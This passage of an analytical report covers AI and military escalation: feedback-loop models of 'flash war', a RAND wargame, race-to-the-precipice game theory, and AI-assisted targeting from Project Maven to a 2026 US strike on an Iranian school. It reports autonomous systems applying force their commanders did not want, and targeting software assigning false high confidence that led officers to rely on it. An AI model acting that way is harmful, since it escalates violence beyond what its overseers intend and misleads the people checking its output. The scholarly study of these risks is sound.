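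Michael Horowitz's "When Speed Kills" (2019) added an argument about fear. It examined greater operational speed and reduced human control, according to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*. Speed can help a country win sooner, but he pointed out, in remarks summarised in NTI's *Risky Business*, that it can also make the country lose sooner. A government that expects to lose within hours, before its leaders can respond, has a reason to strike first. It also has a reason to pre-authorise its weapons to fire, which would make the crisis more dangerous even if the government never chose to attack.

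None of these writers thought automation always makes war more likely. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green warned about speed and automation bias, but also expected some autonomous systems to prevent accidents and give leaders more time in a crisis. Yarynich had made a similar case for the Soviet Perimeter system.

A ban on autonomous weapons would not remove the whole danger either, because leaders who rely on software to understand what is happening may act too quickly. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three American officers, opened an article with a fictional flash war in which the United States and China use nuclear weapons against each other, although neither has deployed fully autonomous weapons.

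CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War* objected that the common fears ignored how armed forces use weapons, as one part of a larger process that includes planning, intelligence and orders. It judged the real risk to be low. But it measured risk by civilian casualties and attacks on friendly forces. A careful process on one side can prevent many of those, but it does not control how the enemy's weapons will respond.

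### A model of two automated forces

A simple model illustrates when such an exchange would grow, though it doesn't estimate the behaviour of any real weapons. Suppose two automated forces, A and B, each answer the other's last attack. B answers every 100 shots from A with 100*b* shots, and A answers every 100 shots from B with 100*a* shots. After one cycle, A's attack is *a* × *b* times as large as before. The exchange grows if *ab* is more than 1 and dies out if *ab* is less than 1.

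If A fires 120 shots for every 100 it receives and B fires 80, *ab* is 0.96 and the fighting slowly dies out, even though A always hits back harder. If both fire 110, *ab* is 1.21 and each cycle is 21 per cent larger than the last. Each side can choose its own response rate, but neither knows the other's, so neither can tell in advance whether the fighting would grow.

Altmann and Sauer mention a case of escalation between two booksellers' pricing programs on Amazon in 2011. The programs reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out the rules from the daily prices. One seller charged 0.9983 times the other's price, and the other charged about 1.27 times the first's. Together, these rules raised the price by roughly 27 per cent a day, even though one program always undercut the other. The exchange was slow enough for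 anyone to stop, but it ran for weeks because nobody was paying attention.

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician and meteorologist, had used a continuous version of this idea to study arms races before the Second World War. Applied to fighting, and without his extra terms for lasting grievances, his equations are:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *αx*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *βy*

Here *x* and *y* are the intensities of each side's attacks. The numbers *k* and *l* measure how strongly each side responds to the other, while *α* and *β* measure how quickly each would calm down if left alone. The fighting dies out if *kl* is less than *αβ* and grows if *kl* is greater.

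Speed alone does not change whether fighting grows or dies out. If software made all four numbers ten times larger, *kl* and *αβ* would both be 100 times larger, and fighting that would have died out would do so sooner. But much of the restraint in a real crisis comes from people who wait, ask questions or decide to let an incident pass. Suppose *k* and *l* are both 0.5 and *α* and *β* are both 1. Then *kl* is 0.25, *αβ* is 1, and the fighting dies out. If automation triples the two responses but leaves the restraint as it was, *kl* becomes 2.25 and the fighting grows.

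Speed also determines how far an exchange can go before anyone reviews it. The table assumes that an officer needs two minutes to notice a problem, understand it and order a halt. It shows the size of A's attacks after those two minutes, as a multiple of its first attack.

| Time for one full cycle | Cycles in two minutes | Both sides respond at 0.9 | Both sides respond at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
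| 60 seconds | 2 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| 30 seconds | 4 | 0.43 | 2.1 |
| 10 seconds | 12 | 0.08 | 9.8 |
| 2 seconds | 60 | Almost nothing | About 93,000 |

In practice, both sides would run out of missiles before reaching the last figure. If A began by firing a single missile and each side had 1,000, both would have used them all in under a minute, before the officer's review could prevent any of the launches.

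Each cycle includes the time weapons take to reach their targets. Two batteries ten kilometres apart, firing missiles at twice the speed of sound, would need about 30 seconds for a cycle, so an exchange at the higher response rate would roughly double during the review. Small drones would take several minutes to cover the same distance, so faster software would make less difference. The shortest cycles are plausible mainly for cyber attacks, radio jamming and swarms that are already close together.

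The model leaves out, among other things, that a destroyed launcher cannot fire back and that real software may ignore small attacks and respond heavily to large ones. Still, it suggests a safeguard. If both sides limited every automatic response to less than the attack that prompted it, each round of the exchange would be smaller than the last. But an enemy who discovered the limit could exploit it by opening with an attack too large for a limited reply to stop.

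### The RAND wargame

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 RAND report by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes one of the first published wargames about these questions. The game was set in East Asia, in a future where autonomous and remotely operated systems are common, and involved the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and North Korea. Experts played the countries and made decisions for them, including how much autonomy to give their forces.

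The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Some systems in autonomous modes responded to unexpected situations with force that the people in charge did not want. To show resolve, players also deliberately gave their machines more freedom. A purely technical account of flash war can miss the risk that a government loosens control of its weapons to frighten an enemy and then cannot prevent the accident it had threatened.

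The report concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signs that an opponent wanted to de-escalate. For example, software that tracks only range and speed may record a ship turning away as a mere change of course, when a captain may recognise it as a concession.

Two equally automated forces can also pose very different risks, depending on which jobs the machines do. If people make the decisions and only machines are at the front, a mistake may destroy some equipment and leave time to talk. The same mistake can kill dozens of sailors if machines make the decisions and people are at the front, and the sailors' government will then come under pressure to retaliate.

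A single game can show that a sequence of events is conceivable and draw attention to choices that planners had overlooked, but it cannot show how likely the sequence is. The RAND game had no comparison group playing the same crisis without autonomous weapons, and different players might have behaved differently. The organisers also had to decide how imaginary machines would react. If they assumed that an autonomous system would fire in an unclear situation, some of the escalation followed from that assumption. Later researchers ran many more games with language models as players, but those games test the models' choices rather than how weapons interact.

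### When the lost aircraft has no pilot

In a series of wargames, the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg gave groups of national security professionals similar crises but varied whether the aircraft involved had a pilot on board. The full results, published in 2022 as "Wargame of Drones", showed that players were more willing to send drones on risky missions but retaliated less when an opponent shot one down, because nobody had died.

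Two real incidents fit his finding. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Donald Trump approved a strike on Iran and then called it off, saying the expected deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. In March 2023 a Russian fighter collided with an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, and the damaged drone went down. The United States protested and kept flying. In both cases the American government also had other reasons to avoid a war, so the absence of a pilot cannot fully explain its restraint.

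Whether drones raise or lower the total risk of escalation depends on both of Lin-Greenberg's results. If having drones leads a government to fly three times as many risky missions, and each mission is half as likely to cause serious escalation, the expected number of escalations rises by half. If it flies only one and a half times as many, the number falls by a quarter. Altmann and Sauer emphasise the first possibility, citing earlier wargames in which unmanned systems made force easier to use. Nobody has good figures for how many more missions governments fly because they have drones.

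The RAND players' behaviour is consistent with his finding in another way. The report suggested that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones. An attacker knows that killing soldiers will probably bring retaliation, but may doubt that destroying machines will. Using drones for a patrol could therefore make an incident more likely, even if it would be easier to forgive.

Lin-Greenberg's evidence concerns remotely piloted aircraft, and in his games people decided how to respond. It therefore supports using machines at the front while people control the response. It is less reassuring about weapons that return fire automatically, because they may do so before anyone can consider that nobody has died.

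### Do wars start by accident?

A broader objection is that governments almost always go to war on purpose. In "Exploding the Powder Keg Myth" (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter examined 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980, looking for pre-emptive wars, in which one side attacks because it believes the other is about to. He found only three, or about 4 per cent: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and the Six-Day War of 1967. One reason, he argued, is that striking first is politically damaging, because it makes a government look like the aggressor to its allies and its own people.

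The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that wars commonly described as accidental resulted from deliberate choices. In his view, leaders may misjudge how long a war will last or who will win, but they decide to fight. Caitlin Talmadge made a related argument in 2019, using Cold War cases to suggest that new technology is seldom an independent cause of escalation, because states that want the option to escalate look for weapons that provide it.

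These are strong reasons to doubt that one malfunctioning drone would start a war between governments that both wanted peace. But Reiter's figure has limits as a guide to automated forces. It counts wars, not crises, so it cannot show how often leaders came close to war. One of the three cases also killed millions, so their rarity is limited reassurance. And the restraint Reiter described depends on leaders considering the political damage they would suffer from launching an attack. If two automated forces have already exchanged hundreds of missiles, those leaders must instead decide whether to stop a battle in which many of their people may have died.

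Blainey's view is easier to reconcile with inadvertent escalation during a war than with a war that starts by accident. Two governments could choose to fight a small war and then lose control of its size. The flash war argument is stronger in this case because the weapons would already be active and their commanders would have permission to use them.

An accident in March 2022 provided a partial test. India unintentionally fired a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile, which crashed in Pakistan without killing anyone. Pakistan's air force tracked it, but the government responded with protests and demands for an explanation. India later dismissed three air force officers. The two nuclear-armed rivals had avoided war after the kind of event that might start one by accident. But there was only one missile, relations were fairly calm that week, and people in Pakistan decided how to respond, whereas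 an automatic system programmed to answer any missile from India would have fired.

In May 2025 the same two countries fought for four days and, for the first time, used large numbers of drones against each other. The fighting grew from strikes on alleged militant sites to missile attacks on air bases before a ceasefire, which shows that drones do not necessarily keep a clash small. As far as the public record shows, people on both sides authorised these steps, so the conflict did not test the claim about machine speed.

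No known battle has tested the theory. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, writes that researchers still lack the evidence to assess the use of AI in nuclear forces empirically. He expects automation bias to be more likely while a technology is new, and too little trust to be more likely once it has become reliable. He thinks a country's confidence that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack matters even more. A government that doubts enough of its missiles would survive has more reason to let machines respond instead of waiting for people to check a warning.

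## Models of racing and neglected safety, 2013 to 2026

A flash war would involve weapons already in service, and their danger would depend partly on how carefully developers had built and tested them. Researchers have used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to explain how rivals who would all prefer a safe technology can still build a dangerous one. Most of their models describe companies or countries competing to create very powerful AI. Weapons programmes face the same choice between speed and caution, though the models fit them less well.

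### Racing to the precipice

The best-known model comes from a short technical report by Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI under these rules:

- Each team has a capability, *c*. Chance sets it between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, with every value equally likely.
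- Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down. The highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e* is the enmity between teams. At 0 they do not care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

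Suppose team A has a capability of 0.8 and team B has 0.6, both teams know this, and enmity is 0.5. If both took every precaution, A would win without a disaster, an outcome worth 1 to A and 0.5 to B. But B could then lower its safety to just under 0.8, overtake A and expect a payoff of almost 0.8 instead of 0.5. A would respond by cutting its own safety a little, B would cut again, and so on.

The cuts end when A's safety has fallen to 0.4. To overtake A, B would then have to cut its own safety below 0.2, leaving it less than a 20 per cent chance of a success worth 1. B does better by staying behind, where it has a 40 per cent chance of benefiting from A's success, which is worth 0.5 to B. A therefore wins the race, with a 60 per cent chance of disaster. The expected payoff is 0.4 for A and 0.2 for B, less than each would get if both had stayed safe. Neither can do better by changing its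 own safety alone, which makes this a Nash equilibrium.

When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 1, A's safety level would be only 0.2, and the chance of disaster would be 80 per cent.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all *n* teams choose the same safety level, *s*. Cutting safety by a small amount, *ε*, raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). A team that knows only its own capability, *x*, chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1). Safety is capped at 1 in both cases.

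The table uses these formulas to give the average chance of disaster in four kinds of race. A higher *µ* means that skill matters more relative to cutting corners.

| Teams | Enmity | *µ* | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

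Less enmity between teams always makes the race safer or leaves the danger unchanged. More teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is safest when teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close has a reason to match that rival's cuts to safety. To reduce the danger, they suggested building trust, sharing technology and merging projects. The percentages depend entirely on the model's rules, especially the rule that each unit of safety reduces progress by a full unit.

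### How much a small lead matters

In this model the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) applies the idea to states developing a dangerous military technology and lets luck play a part. If one state's performance is ahead by *d*, its chance of winning is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins about 55 per cent of the time if *m* is 1 and about 98 per cent if *m* is 20.

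More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more. When states learn each other's capabilities, some find that they are far apart and relax, while others find that they are close and cut corners on safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the second effect outweighs the first only in very decisive races, with *m* above about 6 in their main example. In less decisive races, it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own.

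The paper illustrates its model with historical cases. The Soviet launch of Sputnik revealed a close rival and led the United States to hurry its own satellite, while South Africa's secret bomb did not provoke a race. The missile gap showed that a state can race because it wrongly believes it is behind. These cases fit the model but do not test it, because nobody can measure how decisive each race was and every case had other causes.

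### When safer technology leads to more risk

In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe modelled two states that learn more about a risky technology over time. In each period a state can wait, use a weaker version that it understands well, or use the most powerful version it can build. A disaster hurts both states and is worse for each than losing the race.

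One main finding is that making a technology safer can increase the total risk. A simplified example with one state shows why. Suppose winning is worth 100, losing is worth 50 and a disaster is worth nothing. A cautious version of a weapon has a 5 per cent chance of disaster and otherwise wins half the time, so its expected value is about 71. A powerful version has a 25 per cent chance of disaster and otherwise wins 80 per cent of the time, so its expected value is about 68, and the state chooses the cautious version.

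Engineers then reduce the powerful version's chance of disaster to 15 per cent. Its value rises to about 77, so the state switches to it, and the risk everyone faces triples from 5 to 15 per cent. This is called risk compensation, as when drivers go faster because they have better brakes.

If the rivals were more hostile, so that losing was worth only 10, the state would already have chosen the powerful version at a 25 per cent risk, and the engineers' work would have made everyone safer. Safety research is therefore most likely to backfire when rivals are still holding back from the powerful version.

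Stafford, Trager and Dafoe apply this to autonomous weapons. If governments hold back because they fear civilian deaths or accidental escalation, a modest improvement in reliability could persuade them to deploy weapons that are still dangerous. They suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety findings until the improvement is large, or work on making a less powerful version safer. This would be hard, because researchers seldom know how close a government is to deciding to deploy. Withholding a finding could also leave soldiers using a weapon with a known fault.

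*Safety Not Guaranteed* also qualifies the idea that close races are the most dangerous. A state that is behind but still has a reasonable chance of winning may use a technology it barely understands. If it catches up, it can get the same performance more safely and may become more careful. This happens when the states are very hostile to each other and the weaker one's technology is fairly effective. A state with little hope of winning may give up.

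The weaker state could also agree to stay out of the race for one dangerous technology if the leader shares other discoveries. Stafford and Trager (2022) modelled such a pact in *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes civilian nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites. When the rewards for winning are high, the pact works only if the gap between the two states is neither too small nor too large.

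### Whether rivals can stop together

Since 2025, several researchers have modelled whether rivals could agree to slow down. Their answers depend partly on which game they think the rivals are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers restraint if the other does the same, but races if it expects the other to race.

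*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) In this model, a state's security is its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so any state that slows down loses, and both reduce safety work to the minimum. But the formula omits the harm a disaster would do, so much of the conclusion is already in the assumptions. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) includes that harm and treats the race as a trust dilemma.

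Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues found in their 2026 preprint, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, that either description can be right. In their model, two states choose whether to pause or to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. If the states think a catastrophe would be bad enough, both pause out of self-interest. If they fear losing the race more than a catastrophe, both race. Between these extremes, the result may depend on trust, or the leading state may pause while the weaker one keeps racing. A worse catastrophe has the same effect as lower enmity in *Racing to the precipice*, because losing the race seems mild by comparison.

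In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examined how rivals might stop. In their model, two firms develop a technology that could destroy them both, and each can stop for good at any time. If one stops, the other continues as long as further development would raise its future profits by a larger percentage than the added chance of disaster. For example, it would continue if another month's work raised its future profits by 3 per cent and carried a 2 per cent risk of disaster, but stop if the risk rose to 4 per cent.

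If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, both stop by the time the risk outweighs the gain. They may race until disaster is certain if news of a stop travels slowly, and they will do so if each thinks the other is too likely never to stop. Faster news does not always help, because at moderate levels of trust each firm may wait for the other to stop first.

In September 2026, after several heads of AI companies had backed a slower pace of development, the same economists published *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which models firms that can pause and restart development while safety research advances steadily. In the model, firms race when the danger is low and can restrain themselves when it is high. At intermediate levels, either pattern can sustain itself. Restraint is harder when progress is hidden, because a firm can build a lead before its rival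 notices.

These results seem to contradict the 2013 finding that information is dangerous, but the teams in that model chose their safety level once and could not respond to each other afterwards. Knowing a rival's strength may encourage a team to gamble, while seeing that a rival has stopped makes it safer to stop too. With autonomous weapons, it is hard to see whether a rival has stopped, and inspectors who could examine a weapon's software might also learn how to defeat it. *The Manhattan Trap* cites research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that identifies this conflict between verification and secrecy as a main reason arms control is rare.

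### Technology roulette

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, made a military version of the argument that does not depend on anyone winning a race. In *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, he accepted that the United States had good reasons to seek better technology than its opponents, but argued that superiority is not the same as security. He expected complex new technologies to produce accidents, sabotage and unintended effects, and thought the American armed forces would sometimes lose control of what they had created.

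Superior weapons may deter an enemy from attacking, but they do not prevent accidents. A new technology also tends to spread soon after it is invented, often to countries with lower safety standards and less money to spend on safety. As more countries acquire it, their systems can interact in more ways. Two countries with autonomous weapons form one pair whose systems might meet, while ten countries form 45 pairs. A country that innovates to stay ahead can therefore increase the risk of accidents for itself as well as others.

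Danzig thought that keeping a human in the loop provided little protection and would provide less over time. The Patriot shootdowns support this view, but officers have caught nuclear false alarms by checking separate sensor data, which is evidence against it.

Danzig proposed three kinds of remedy. The armed forces should shift some of their effort from preparing for enemy attacks to planning for accidents. Engineers should design systems so that failures do less damage and recovery is easier, because adding such protections once a military depends on a technology is very expensive. The United States should also help its opponents control their own technology, through agreed reporting of accidents, shared controls, joint contingency plans and treaties. Danzig admitted that nobody could reliably estimate the risks, so we cannot tell from his argument how much superiority a country should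 give up to reduce them.

### Is there an arms race?

Many politicians and researchers speak of an AI arms race as a fact. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025) expected the race between the United States and China to intensify as AGI came closer. That race covers much more than weapons, and private companies provide most of the money.

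Scharre rejected the term "arms race" in his 2021 article *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*. He used the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, which was based on abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more rivals. Wallace considered growth of 4 to 5 per cent a year, after inflation, normal and growth of more than 10 per cent a sign of an arms race. Scharre cited an estimate that the United States spent $5 billion on military AI research in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the Pentagon's budget. Doubling that amount would have raised the total budget by only 0.7 per cent.

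American budgets have since grown. The Pentagon's request for the 2026 fiscal year included $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems, about 1.3 per cent of a national defence request of roughly $1 trillion. This figure includes money for buying drones and uncrewed boats, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier one. The total request was about 13 per cent higher than the year before, and in January 2026 President Trump called for $1.5 trillion in 2027. Increases of that size exceed Wallace's threshold, but AI accounted for only a small part of the 2026 request.

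Comparable Chinese figures are scarce. China's official military budget grew by 7.2 per cent in 2025, which is below the threshold, but it does not show how much went to AI. In 2021 Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues at Georgetown University used procurement records to estimate that the Chinese armed forces spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The small size of military AI spending is therefore weaker evidence against an arms race than it was in 2021. But the available figures do not show two rivals raising their total military spending at abnormal rates because of AI.

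Scharre's main concern was that officials who believed they were in an arms race, whether or not that label was accurate, might deploy AI before testing it properly. He therefore advised governments to avoid talk of an arms race and to show rivals that they were investing in testing. His best example of neglected testing was the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors. The programme had planned 103 tests of a dangerous airflow condition but carried out only 33. In April 2000 that condition contributed to a crash that killed 19 American servicemembers.

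The Osprey is better evidence for his point about testing than for his point about rivalry, because its programme manager blamed a funding deadline rather than a foreign competitor. Less talk of an arms race would remove one reason to hurry, but programmes would still face budget deadlines.

### What the models leave out

Real weapons programmes rarely end with one winner. An army with a better drone may have an advantage for a few months, until its opponent copies the drone or learns to jam it. This makes losing one round less harmful than in the models and weakens the reason to gamble, although a country at war may feel that it cannot risk losing even one.

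The models also treat each state as a single decision-maker. In the United States, however, a major weapon has to pass through procurement rules, and some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials. In 1983 Congress created an independent office to oversee realistic testing, which must report on a major weapon before full production begins. The office can delay a weapon that political leaders want quickly, but leaders can also weaken the office, as the Pentagon did in 2025 when it cut the staff by about half. A slow bureaucracy does not guarantee careful testing. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* notes that the F-35 fighter took 25 years to reach its first operational deployment, yet went into production before its first test flight.

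Commanders have reasons of their own to want reliable weapons. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) expects war to encourage hasty deployment, but acknowledges that armed forces may prefer slower, more reliable systems when mistakes would have severe consequences. Some safety work also makes a weapon more effective, since a missile that identifies targets correctly wastes fewer shots. In *Racing to the precipice*, halving the amount by which safety slows a team has the same effect as doubling *µ*. With two teams and enmity at 1, this would reduce the chance of disaster from 67 per cent to 33 per cent if each team knew only its own capability, and to 42 per cent if each knew both. Not every precaution makes a weapon more effective. Requiring a person to approve each shot may prevent escalation but slow the weapon down, so a commander who wants reliable targeting could still object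 to that requirement.

Officials may not know how capable or safe their own technology is. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* describes how competition between the armed services and programme managers' need for money encourage exaggerated promises. The US Navy spent about $500 million over 15 years on an electromagnetic gun before cancelling it in 2021. In the models, ignorance makes teams cautious because they know they are ignorant, but officials who wrongly believe a weapon is ready have no such reason for caution. The article recommends independent reviews and releasing money in stages.

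Several models also treat progress in safety as outside the rivals' control. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that safety improves at the same fixed rate for everyone, and lists this among its limitations. Armed forces can choose how much to invest in safety. The US Navy's submarine force has kept its accident rate extremely low through strict procedures, including a safety programme called SUBSAFE. The Soviet and later Russian submarine force, its main rival for decades, has had a much higher rate.

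## AI-assisted targeting from Project Maven to the Minab strike, 2017 to 2026

American drones over Iraq and Syria were recording far more video than analysts could watch, so in April 2017 Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary, set up Project Maven to help them. Its engineers trained software to recognise 38 kinds of object in the footage. The software drew boxes around objects on a screen, and people decided what the objects were. By the end of the year, analysts in the Middle East were using the software against the Islamic State group.

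Nine years later, a descendant of that software helped plan more than 1,000 strikes on Iran in a single day, one of which destroyed a primary school. The missiles that hit the school flew to coordinates that people had chosen and approved, so they were not autonomous weapons.

### From drone video to target lists

Google supplied some of Maven's early image-recognition software. When its contract became public in March 2018, the company said the software only flagged images for people to review. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter arguing that Google should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google announced it would not renew the contract. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, but dropped that rule in 2025.

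Maven continued after Google withdrew, and Palantir, a data analytics company, took over much of the work. The Google employees had objected early, when Collingridge thought a technology was easiest to change. But they could influence only one supplier, and they could not point to any accident.

Under Palantir, the project grew into the Maven Smart System. Military Times describes a platform that combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals, classifies possible targets, recommends weapons and assembles strike plans. Palantir's contract is worth $1.3 billion. The system's main attraction is that it saves labour. In 2024 Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported that about 20 people in an Army corps using Maven could match the output of a targeting staff of more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. The corps hoped to reach 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, or one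 every 72 seconds for each of those 20 people.

In early tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. In 2021 an Air Force general described an experimental targeting program that was right about 25 per cent of the time but assigned its results 90 per cent confidence. Machine vision has improved since then. These figures measure only how well software recognises objects in pictures, so they are of little use in assessing a target that comes from an old database entry.

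The newest addition to Maven is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. In late 2024 the AI company Anthropic agreed to supply its model, Claude, to American defence and intelligence agencies through Palantir. Accounts of Claude's role in the Iran war differ. The Decoder reported that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, and Military Times reported that it ranked targets and drafted legal justifications for striking them. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Nobody outside the government and its contractors can check which account is right. When the war began, Anthropic and the Pentagon were in a public dispute over limits on the model's military use.

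### Where people decide

The "kill chain" is the military term for the steps from gathering information to carrying out an attack. The table shows a simplified version for a planned strike on a fixed site, based on Military Times for Maven and The New Indian Express for the human reviews.

| Step | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Combines images, signals and database entries | Analysts enter and update the information |
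| Nominate | Classifies and ranks possible targets | Intelligence officers choose which to put forward |
| Review | Displays the evidence in one place | Imagery specialists check the site, and lawyers assess whether an attack would be legal |
| Plan | Recommends weapons | Planners choose a weapon and an aiming point |
| Approve | Presents the finished plan | A commander accepts or rejects it |
| Strike | Guides the missile to its coordinates | A crew launches it |

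In principle, people have several chances to stop a mistake. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for operations in the Middle East, said during the war that humans always made the final decision about what to attack and when. But most of the people in the later steps assess information from earlier steps rather than collecting fresh evidence, and automation bias may make them less likely to question it when it is shown in a polished display.

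### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel's war in Gaza had already raised doubts about how effective human approval is as a safeguard. In 2023 and 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported on two Israeli targeting systems in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*. The Gospel recommends buildings to attack, and Lavender rates how likely individual people are to belong to an armed group. Six intelligence officers told Abraham that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. They said the army had checked a sample and found that about 10 per cent of the identifications were wrong, yet officers often spent only about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

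If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were marked by mistake. At 20 seconds each, one officer could have approved the whole list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. Checking that a target is male would catch very few errors, since a man with no connection to Hamas would pass.

The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Abraham's sources were anonymous, and outsiders cannot inspect the system, so the dispute is unresolved. If the sources were right, commanders knew about the error rate and accepted it, along with a set number of civilian deaths for each suspected militant, so Lavender is only partly a case of unintended harm.

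### The school at Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, stood on land that had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. In satellite images from 2013, the two shared one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* describes images from 2018 showing a football field and brightly painted structures. The school also had a website. American military databases still listed the site as an IRGC facility.

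An American intelligence analyst noticed some of the changes in 2019 and wrote a note about them. The note went into a system not connected to the main targeting database, so the old classification stayed in place. According to The Free Press Journal, targeting officials relied on images about seven years old that did not show the school. Images of that age would be from about 2019, after the football field had appeared, so either someone missed the field or the images were older than reported.

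In early 2026, negotiations between the United States and Iran collapsed, and the Trump administration ordered an overwhelming opening attack. According to The New Indian Express, officials told Bloomberg that staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days. Some of the target records carried warnings that they were out of date and needed review. Three people familiar with the decisions told CNN that senior commanders approved some of these targets anyway. Two of them said that the reason was "expediency" and that the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

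The Pentagon had also dismissed most of the people whose job was to look for civilians near a target. In 2019, after a series of deadly strikes in Iraq and Afghanistan, Congress had passed a law ordering it to reduce civilian casualties. The resulting teams helped commanders confirm that targets were military and draw up "no strike" lists, which included schools (Michigan Public, 2026). Under Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, the Pentagon cut the teams by about 90 per cent. CENTCOM's team went from ten people to one. The command later refilled a few posts, but nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site before the attack.

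Officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that some officers at CENTCOM had relied too heavily on Maven, believing that it would flag old or contradictory intelligence. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders then reviewed the site, and confidence in its classification as a military site remained high throughout.

The war began on 28 February 2026, a school day in Iran. The school came under attack at about 10.45 a.m., according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which summarises Bloomberg's findings, reports two missiles, both American Tomahawks.

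Early estimates of the death toll were the highest. Iranian authorities told The New York Times that at least 175 people had died, and Iranian state media later reported 168 dead, most of them children. Amnesty International gave a toll of 156, including 120 children. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor gave the same two figures and that independent investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children.

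Most of these numbers depend at least partly on information from Iran's government. In Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, an Iranian-American journalist objected that nobody else had confirmed them. Human Rights Watch (2026) compared lists of the dead with names and ages on body bags and coffins, and matched some of them. The later estimates are close enough to each other that a death toll of about 155 is likely.

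### What the inquiries found

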